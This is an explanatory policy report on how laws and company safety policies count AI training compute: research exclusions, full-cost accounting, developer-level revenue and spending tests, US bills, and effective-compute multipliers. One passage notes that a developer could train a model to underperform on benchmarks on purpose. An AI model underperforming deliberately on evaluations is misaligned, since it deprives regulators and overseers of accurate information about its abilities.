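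The Commission can also designate such a student as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it is below the compute threshold. The Commission first has to notice the model, so it would help if developers reported any in-house teacher on a separate line. A regulator could then see that a model with 0.5 units of its own training had learned from a model with 10, without treating the two as equally capable. If the teacher is a rival's model, the developer could name it and leave its compute blank.

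### How the rule avoids dividing up research

The EU rule excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's example is exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. The exclusion covers most of the shared costs that are hard to allocate, including those of ablations, abandoned designs and much of what labs learn from failed runs. Development work of this general kind took 82% of the recorded GPU-hours for Olmo 3.

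Under the exclusion, every model's share of research compute is zero, which settles the allocation problem for legal purposes. The 5 units of ablations in the example may have helped three models, or may help ten more later, but a lab calculating its EU count doesn't have to choose a rule for dividing them, or revise an old model's count when a new model uses the same method.

The remaining compute is fairly easy to trace, because it is clear whether a model started from a given set of weights, and the developer should have a record of the data it trained on. The EU rule counts the compute behind these inputs in full for each model that uses them, apart from the exceptions for teachers and public data. If models A, B and C all train on the same private synthetic text, the compute used to make it counts three times, once for each model. The compute used to search for a network design they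 share doesn't count toward any of them.

Erben and colleagues leave out discarded experiments for a similar reason. They regard this work as advancing the field in general, like the experiments behind earlier papers, which a developer benefits from without counting. A lab that runs its own ablations can therefore have the same count for a model as a lab that reads about the results. This is sensible if the aim is to estimate what a model can do, because a model is no more capable when its developer ran the experiments itself.

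The drawback is that research can lower a model's count while raising the developer's total compute. Suppose that without the 5 units of ablations, the lab would have needed 6 units of pre-training instead of 3 to reach the same performance. The ablations then lower the EU count from 7.5 to 4.5 but raise the lab's total compute by 2 units. The count still accurately reflects how the lab trained the model, but it would be a poor guide to how much compute the lab needed to develop it.

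### When an AI agent learns the lesson

The words "by humans" cause a problem now that AI agents do some of the research, because the count for the same model and experiments can depend on whether a person reads the results. Suppose an agent runs all the ablations in the example, chooses the best settings and changes the training code, and no person looks at the results. The exclusion, read literally, doesn't apply, because no human learned anything. The Commission's general rule would then add the 5 units of ablations to the count, raising it from 4.5 to 9.5. If the agent also learned from the failed run, the count would be 11.5, above 10²⁶.

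The word "only" makes the literal reading even harder to apply. If a researcher uses an experiment to choose a network design and an agent uses the same experiment to set the learning rate, the experiment has helped through more than what people learned from it. A lab would have to find out who used each result, and it could lower its count by asking an employee to read and approve everything the agent did. The regulator wouldn't learn much about the model from a count that depends on who used the results.

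Counting agents' research would also bring back the allocation problem. If the 5 units of ablations helped three models, the lab would have to count them in full for each model or divide them by one of the rules it had been able to avoid. The compute used to run the agent would raise the same problem.

Automated research of this kind is older than language-model agents. In Google's search for the Evolved Transformer, a program made almost all the comparisons, but people decided to use the winning design, so the search fits the exclusion reasonably well. It would be odd for the whole search to count just because a program also made the final choice.

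The purpose of the exclusion suggests a better reading. The Commission excludes research that changes what developers know, and it includes computation that produces the model's weights or private training data. An agent's experiments can do either, and the two questions from Erben and colleagues help to separate them because neither question mentions people:

| What the agent does | EU rule, read by its purpose | Erben and colleagues' questions |
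|---|---|---|
| Tests 50 learning rates in separate small runs | Not counted | Not counted |
| Writes private training examples and keeps a tenth | All counted | Not counted if reusable |
| Writes new exercises based on the model's current mistakes | Counted if private | Counted |
| Trains a small model to filter data | Not counted | Not counted |
| Continues the final run from the best of several branches | Only the chosen branch counted | Only the chosen branch counted |

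It would still be hard to decide what to count if a lab saved the agent's notes and code from the ablations and later trained a model on them. The notes would then be private synthetic data, and the compute used to write them would count. It is less clear whether the 5 units used for the ablations would count too, since the agent couldn't have written the notes without the results. The Commission's example of 100 samples suggests including whatever was necessary to create the data, but the Commission's text refers only to the operations that generate the data. Leaving out the ablations seems more consistent with how it treats the training of teachers.

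The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. It could remove most of the uncertainty by dropping the words "by humans" and excluding any experiment that contributes neither weights nor training data to the model, regardless of who or what learns from it.

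## Counting all development compute, or the developer's total

The EU rule avoids dividing up research by leaving most of it out of a model's count. A regulator could instead count everything a developer spends on a model, including experiments. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose such a standard in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. A regulator could also measure the developer's total spending or revenue rather than measuring models, as several US laws partly do.

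### Seven principles for a full count

Casper and colleagues want to stop developers from making a model look cheap by moving work into activities that a law doesn't count. Their example is the figure of less than $6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3. DeepSeek improved V3 by distilling R1, another of its models, but the figure doesn't include the cost of training R1. They propose seven principles:

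1. Count all the technical costs and compute of a project.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer gets free from others.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates when exact figures aren't available.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that passing either one is enough.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

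A full count includes calculations that the chips perform but the final model doesn't strictly need, such as multiplying by zero. It also includes the compute used to prepare data, train a teacher model and train versions that the developer later discards. The full count for the model in the previous section's example would be 21.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.5 × 10²⁵ under the EU rule.

A change in the wording of the main principle could exclude some failed runs from the count. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, required developers to count all technical costs and compute, "not simply theoretical, proximal, or upstream ones". Casper and colleagues gave discarded branches as an example of work that isn't directly upstream of the final model but should still count. In the third version, from July 2025, the principle covers what is "upstream of the final AI system". A literal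 reading would exclude a failed run that contributed nothing to the system, which would lower the count in the example from 21.6 to 19.6.

The third version still criticises rules that exclude discarded branches, so Casper and colleagues probably mean "upstream" to cover everything a developer did while developing the final system. A law based on the proposal would need to say so, because a developer with a large failed run would prefer the narrower reading.

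### What developers could leave out

Casper and colleagues propose exempting free, open resources because the compute that went into them is often unknown and because everyone else can use them too. This exemption can produce a very different count from the EU rule on inherited weights. If a company adds 1 unit of training to someone else's open model that took 9 units, its count is 1 under this proposal and 10 under the EU rule. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to treat such cases separately, as SB 1047 did with its lower threshold for modified models.

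Without a further condition, a developer could publish its own half-finished model and then build on it without counting the earlier work. To prevent this, regulators could still count anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before it began developing the new model. Formal partners would count as one developer, so two companies couldn't avoid the rule by passing a model between them. This is stricter than the EU rule, which lets a lab remove synthetic data from its count by publishing it.

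The exemption for reducing risk is harder to apply. It would cover filtering child abuse material out of training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests and testing for national security risks. But training often makes a model both safer and more useful, and such training would count in full. Developers would have to justify each exemption in their itemised report. The EU's exclusion of evaluations and red-teaming is simpler because nobody has to prove why the developer ran a test.

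Some items would have to be estimates. Epoch AI reports that synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for the model phi-4, whose developers generated the data with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A customer who buys such output can't see how many operations it took, but can estimate the number from the price and the market value of compute. Casper and colleagues compare this to how accountants estimate the fair value of assets.

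They want separate thresholds because developers can trade cost against compute. Data written by people is expensive but takes almost no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. Separate thresholds would also avoid the problem with SB 1047, under which a fall in GPU prices could have taken a model outside the law.

### Staff and shared experiments

The count leaves out human labour, general operations and hardware purchases. Leaving out labour removes a large cost and creates a loophole. If a lab pays a contractor $50 million for training examples, the purchase presumably counts towards the cost threshold, but if the lab's own employees write the same examples, their pay is labour and doesn't count.

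Excluding hardware purchases makes sense for a cluster that will train many models, but the lab still has to price the chip time each model used, at either cloud rates or amortised cost.

Casper and colleagues admit that basic research is a grey area, because a company never carries out research projects in complete isolation. They rely on the itemised report to make a developer's choices visible, which helps with honesty but doesn't tell the developer what to report.

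Suppose a lab runs one experiment that takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses the results in ten models, each of which takes another 5 × 10²⁵. The lab has used 56 units of 10²⁵ FLOP in all. The principles don't settle which of these counts is correct:

| Treatment of the experiment | Count per model | Sum | Models above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research, not counted | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Divided equally | 5.6 | 56 | 0 |
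| Charged to the first user | 11 for one, 5 for the rest | 56 | 1 |
| Counted in full for each | 11 | 110 | 10 |

Counting the experiment in full for each model best serves the aim of preventing gaming, but one experiment then puts all ten models above the threshold. Dividing it equally rewards the lab for having many models. It would be simpler to report shared experiments once for the whole lab and keep them out of each model's count. Casper and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that regulators may want to cover developers or families of models, but their reason is that many models are nearly identical.

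A full count can also penalise research that makes training more efficient. The ablations in the previous section's example lowered the EU count, but they would raise a full count by 2 units for a model with the same performance. A rival that read about the results and copied the recipe would have a lower count than the lab that ran the ablations.

A full count probably wouldn't discourage much research at the largest labs, because once a model is above the threshold, further experiments add no new obligations. The incentive to cut research matters most for labs just below the threshold, and a full count would bring more labs close to it. At Olmo 3's ratio of total to final compute, a lab would reach 10²⁶ FLOP with a final run of about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator that adopted a full count would need to raise the threshold or accept covering many more models.

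### Measuring the developer instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law should cover large AI developers and not depend on the properties of particular models. They list several questions that any compute count has to settle. If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? Does a training technique count if it brought no improvement? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it count as training compute?

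Automated research raises a harder problem. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a new network design, then trains a smaller model with that design. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the smaller model should be covered because of where its design came from, and whether the same should apply to any later design that the smaller model helps discover. They accept that lawmakers could answer these questions, but they worry that states would answer them differently, that developers would keep models just below the threshold, and that regulators would spend their time auditing training runs without making anyone safer.

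They also doubt that training compute is a good guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics but probably used well under 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Other risks come from the company rather than any one model, for instance if the company fails to protect a valuable algorithm from theft or an employee sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a capable agent and the other can explain how to make biological weapons.

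Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which US regulators often treat differently according to size. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs change much more slowly, so approving them one at a time makes more sense. The comparison with banks is most convincing for requirements such as security and regular reporting. Erben and colleagues, who otherwise favour compute thresholds, note that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. A developer that reports every few months doesn't have to decide which updates count as new models.

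A law could measure a developer in several ways:

- **Yearly R&D compute** includes experiments, failed runs and teachers, but not salaries.
- **Yearly R&D spending** adds salaries and data, and is closer to what company accounts report.
- **Revenue** is the easiest to check, but it measures sales, not development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative test that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. On compute spending alone, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 would have been well above that threshold, and MiniMax and Z.ai far below it.

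Under this test, a lab doesn't have to divide an experiment among ten models, but it still has to separate R&D from everything else. Anthropic, for example, treats its compute as one pool for training, research and serving users, and a company might train models at night on chips that serve customers during the day. A test based on salaries has the same difficulty with an engineer who works on both an AI model and a search engine. These divisions are easier to make than dividing research among models, because a computing job usually has a clear purpose when it runs, but labs could still game them.

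The amount of compute a dollar threshold represents also changes with prices. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. If rents double, it buys half as much, so a lab can pass the threshold without doing any more research. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because companies change more slowly than models. That seems plausible over a year or two, but recent swings in GPU prices make it less certain.

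### Subsidiaries, large firms and small labs

A developer could try to avoid a company-wide threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this in other fields, for example by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this tactic to be easier to spot in AI because so few companies are at the frontier.

Large companies with small AI units pose another difficulty. A revenue test alone would cover every large retailer and bank, so lawmakers have to combine it with a test of whether the company develops advanced AI. A test of AI spending avoids this problem if the company can identify that spending in its accounts.

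The most serious objection is that a small company could make one dangerous model, particularly if better methods or distillation make such models cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer. They suggest that separate rules could cover the developers just behind the frontier if there were few enough to manage. If there were too many, governments might have to restrict who could own or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They argue that society would also need much stronger defences for its critical infrastructure.

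They still think the largest developers would need their own rules in that situation. That supports having a developer-level test, but only weakly supports relying on one alone. A model-level threshold can also miss a small dangerous model, but it doesn't depend on how much else the company spends.

### What US laws measure

California, New York and Illinois base their rules on both the model and the developer. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

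A developer's revenue can lag far behind its research spending. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, but its 2024 revenue was $390 million, so on its own sales it would not have been a large frontier developer in 2025 if the law had been in force. Counting its investors' revenue might have changed that. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that affiliates could include major investors, though the legal test is whether one company controls another. The affiliate rule is clearer for xAI, because SpaceX owns it and SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites therefore counts too.

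California's legislators recognised that smaller companies' models might in future pose catastrophic risks and require another law. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Revenue does well on simplicity and verification. A full count of development compute would do badly on all three criteria, because it depends on experiments that outsiders can't see and that the developer may not have run yet.

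The New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) originally defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. The bill counted only final training runs, priced at average US cloud rates when training began, so a developer could spend billions on experiments without adding to the total.

The $100 million test made a difference only to developers whose frontier models were all distilled. An ordinary frontier model had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, so anyone who trained one automatically passed the test. The bill also counted a model distilled from an ordinary frontier model as a frontier model if its own final run cost more than $5 million, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at $2 an hour. A company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have had to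 make 17 such models to become a large developer.

New York later replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also drops the rule on distilled models. A small model distilled from a very large one is now a frontier model only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations. Illinois uses the same compute and revenue tests, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

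In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a test of development spending. In the version introduced in July, any developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations has basic duties. The higher tiers, which Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out, depend on totals over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main added duties |
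|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Risk framework and yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing independent assessment |

A lab that spent a steady $400 million a year would reach $1 billion after two and a half years but would never pass Ball and Ramakrishnan's yearly test. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, estimates that the top tier would include about five companies.

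The bill counts spending whether accountants expense it, capitalise it or amortise it. A developer that buys an $800 million cluster for training would apparently count the full price when it pays, instead of spreading it over the life of the chips. If it also uses the cluster to serve customers, it has to decide how much of the price is "attributable" to development, and the definition doesn't explain how. The definition also includes spending on security and evaluation, whereas Casper and colleagues exempt work that reduces risk. A developer close to $1 billion could therefore move into a higher tier by testing its models more thoroughly.

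The bill's definition of affiliates mentions only companies that control each other, or share an owner, "through an intermediary", while California's also covers direct control. Read literally, the bill might not treat a parent company and a subsidiary it owns directly as affiliates. This looks like a drafting mistake, but it could let a developer divide its spending between the two companies.

Four invented developers show how much the choice of test matters. All but the small lab have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations:

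| Developer | State laws | $1 billion yearly test | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company: $10 billion revenue, $5 billion AI spending a year | Large | Covered | Very large |
| Retailer: $50 billion revenue, $200 million AI spending a year | Large | Not covered | Basic duties |
| Research lab: no revenue, $2 billion AI spending a year | Basic duties | Covered | Basic duties |
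| Small lab: $20 million revenue, one dangerous model below 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

*Congress moves at tech pace* praises the FRONTIER Act for closing a loophole in an earlier draft, under which a well-funded research lab without revenue would have had no duties. But such a lab would still avoid the risk framework and yearly audit, however much it spent, because those apply only to the large tier, which requires revenue as well as spending.

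LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September 2026. Trahan has since revised it, so the tiers may have changed. Congress also has two other proposals for regulating frontier AI, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three had become law by early December.

In the July version, a federal official would review the FRONTIER Act's thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. If better training methods let a lab build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law to lower the threshold. Casper and colleagues recommend reviews every three or six months, with changes in either direction as technology develops.

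## Adjusting training compute for better methods

A fixed compute threshold misses more capable models as training methods improve, because labs can reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier compares a lab's methods with those of an earlier reference date. If a lab trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its methods are five times as efficient as the reference methods, the model's effective compute is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the amount a lab using the reference methods would have needed to match the model.

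Method research therefore counts by its result instead of the compute it used. In the earlier example, 5 units of ablations let a lab use 3 units of pre-training instead of 6. Measured against the old recipe, the multiplier is 2, so the pre-training counts as 6 units however much compute the ablations used.

### Measuring the gain from one technique

Compute-equivalent gain is the same idea applied to a single technique:

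compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new one

Researchers measure the gain from a better method by training one model with the old method and one with the new until both reach the same score on text that neither has seen, then comparing the compute used. If the old method takes 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one takes 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is a factor of 4.

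*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the gains from individual techniques in small language models by changing one component at a time. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2x. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a gain of 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so the techniques' benefits partly overlap. A lab therefore can't calculate its overall multiplier from a list of individual results. It also can't credit each technique with a fixed share, because what one technique adds depends on which others the lab already uses.

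The measure also stops being useful when the old method could not have reached the new performance at a realistic cost. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold by 2019. They warn that this figure may greatly understate progress, because it covers only a task that computers could already do in 2012. For newer abilities, the multiplier can be so large that it means little.

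Some useful research doesn't change the multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, a faster way of running part of a Transformer, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. It lowers a run's dollar cost but leaves its effective compute the same.

### Why estimates of overall progress disagree

Researchers can estimate overall progress in methods from the record of past models or from new experiments. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of past language models and estimated that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

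*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models using a capability score estimated from benchmark results. One check identifies models that needed less compute than any earlier model with a similar score. Another tracks how scores rise over time among models with similar compute. These comparisons use real models instead of small replicas, but they depend on what each developer counted as training compute. A student model can look very efficient because its compute count leaves out the teacher.

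Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual methods. In small models, the methods accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold, based on their experiments and estimates from other research. They then estimated that the gain would grow to 3,360-fold at 2023 compute budgets.

| Estimate | Method | Period | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match one image classifier | 2012–2019 | 44 |
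| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit to past language models | 2012–2023 | 22,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Experiments and published estimates | 2012–2023 | Under 100 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets | Extrapolation from experiments | 2012–2023 | 3,360 |

The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain part of the gap, since Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. The statistical estimate may also be too high. They cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for the link between a model's size and its measured efficiency could lower that estimate about tenfold, to below their own.

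### Gains that grow with scale

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for most of the difference between the small-model figure and the 2023 figure. The gain from this one change depends heavily on where researchers measure it:

| Scale of the comparison | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Very small models with weak performance | 7.9 |
| Small models with better performance | 29 |
| Compute budgets of 2017 | About 77 |
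| Compute budgets of 2023, early Transformer | 352 |

The first three rows of the table compare the LSTM with a modern Transformer, while the last row compares it with an early one, so the table, if anything, understates the growth. Another change that mattered more at larger scale came around 2022, when developers began to use more of each compute budget to train on more text and less to make the model larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets. Each of the other techniques they tested gave roughly the same gain at every scale.

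If gains grow with scale, a single multiplier can be badly wrong. A lab that measured the Transformer's gain in a very small test and applied it to a 2023-sized run would have understated the run's effective compute by a factor of more than 40. A small lab and a large one can also have different multipliers even if they use identical methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain from better methods at 10¹⁶ FLOP to be a factor of perhaps 20, which is less than the gain from better chips over ten years.

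The choice of reference matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use only part of their network for each token. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A model in this series trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for 2023, would have an effective compute of 2.6 × 10²² FLOP measured against an ordinary Transformer and roughly 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP measured against the LSTM. Only the LSTM figure is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

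Ho and colleagues had considered this kind of scale dependence but left it out of their main model because it hardly improved the fit to past data. That data is a weak test because models grew larger as methods improved, so gains from scale can easily show up in a statistical fit as gains over time. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by running controlled experiments, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters. That is less than a thousandth as many as the larger Olmo 3, so the 2023 figures are a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

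*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the experiments as conclusive evidence against the usual formula, in which capability is efficiency multiplied by compute. That seems too strong for results from such small models, but its alternative is a useful illustration of what scale dependence could mean. With A for the quality of the methods and T for training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

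If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 20 adds nothing until the lab has more compute. In this deliberately extreme case, a lab could pay for excellent research and see no benefit for years. The paper's less pessimistic explanation is that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute.

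### Some operations improve a model far more than others

Effective compute also tries to account for differences in how much each operation improves a model, which the EU rule ignores by weighting every operation equally. Epoch AI illustrates these differences with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. It assumes that OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning, which probably took less than 10% of the compute used for pre-training. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

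If GPT-4o took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, as estimated earlier, reasoning training would bring o1's unadjusted total to at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training compute. By that estimate, o1's effective compute would be about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training doesn't account for all of the improvement, however, because the tested version of o1 also used more computation before answering, which adds to the cost of every run. A fairer comparison would give both models the same budget for that computation or report scores at several budgets. Epoch AI also acknowledges that o1's starting point and training compute are best guesses.

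DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a second example. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Both examples are good evidence that a plain FLOP count can mislead. But they come from the early days of reasoning training, when large gains still took little compute, so they are a poor basis for predicting what the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would achieve.

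### Use in company safety policies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last model to receive one. Anthropic defined a fourfold increase as the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from quadrupling the older model's training compute. It could therefore estimate effective compute from test scores without measuring the gain from each technique.

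This definition covered only pre-trained models. Anthropic had no comparable measure for later fine-tuning or better prompting, so it measured these improvements by time and also required an assessment after six months' worth of them. The policy appeared after o1, when much of the progress was coming from improvements made after pre-training.

Anthropic had already had trouble with an older rule that required a sixfold "scaling buffer", and it acknowledges in its version history that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a new risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, with no fourfold trigger.

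Effective compute still appears there in a footnote about the pace of AI progress. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. At twice that pace, one year would bring two years of progress, or a scaleup of about 81-fold. Anthropic uses this example to explain one of its signs that AI is dramatically speeding up AI research.

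OpenAI set a lower trigger in December 2023, when it promised to evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also places fully autonomous AI research in its highest risk level, and gives the example of a model that finds and confirms a twofold efficiency improvement by itself.

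The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), drops the doubling rule. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents that substantially extend what AI can do and distilled models that prove unexpectedly capable. OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does depend on compute thresholds set by law.

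Both companies replaced a numerical trigger with a judgement about capability. This suits a developer that can test its own models, but outsiders can't check as easily whether the company applied the rule correctly.

### Why regulators might adjust the threshold instead

The Joint Research Centre study considers two alternatives to a compute threshold, neither of which is effective compute. The first is a threshold on training cost. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million, half the $14 million implied by the H100 prices used earlier. They regard a cost threshold as feasible but see little advantage in it. Regulators would have to update it as chips improve, and it is unclear whether the cost should include researchers' pay and experiments.

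The second alternative is a threshold on benchmark scores, which measure ability directly. But scores can change with the wording of a question, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose. Regulators also can't use benchmarks before a model exists. Erben and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks into one score to reduce some of these problems.

They would account for better methods by lowering the threshold. If everyone's methods became five times as efficient, lowering the threshold from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cover the same models as keeping it at 10²⁵ and counting effective compute. A regulator would then need one estimate of the efficiency gain for the whole industry instead of a multiplier for each lab. The drawback is that labs with poor methods would face the lower threshold too.

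However, Erben and colleagues don't think better methods always call for a lower threshold. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so it might have to rise if the largest training runs keep growing. The Commission can still designate a smaller model because of its abilities.

### Why a multiplier can't divide the research bill

Effective compute measures the strength of a model's training inputs, but it can't determine how to divide research costs. The hypothetical lab from earlier spent $120 million on a network design for models B and C, whose final runs cost $30 million and $60 million. Suppose the design doubled the efficiency of both runs. Without it, the lab would have had to spend another $30 million on B and $60 million on C to get the same performance. The design therefore saved $90 million, $30 million less than it cost, even though it doubled both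 models' effective compute.

The multiplier is 2 for both models whether the lab splits the $120 million equally, charges it all to B as the first user, or copies the design from a rival for free. The lab could charge in proportion to savings, which would give B $40 million and C $80 million. If the multiplier grew with scale and was 3 for C, the savings would be $30 million for B and $120 million for C, and the charges would become $24 million and $96 million. Better measurements would make the estimates of savings more accurate, but the lab would still have to choose whether to divide the cost in proportion to them.
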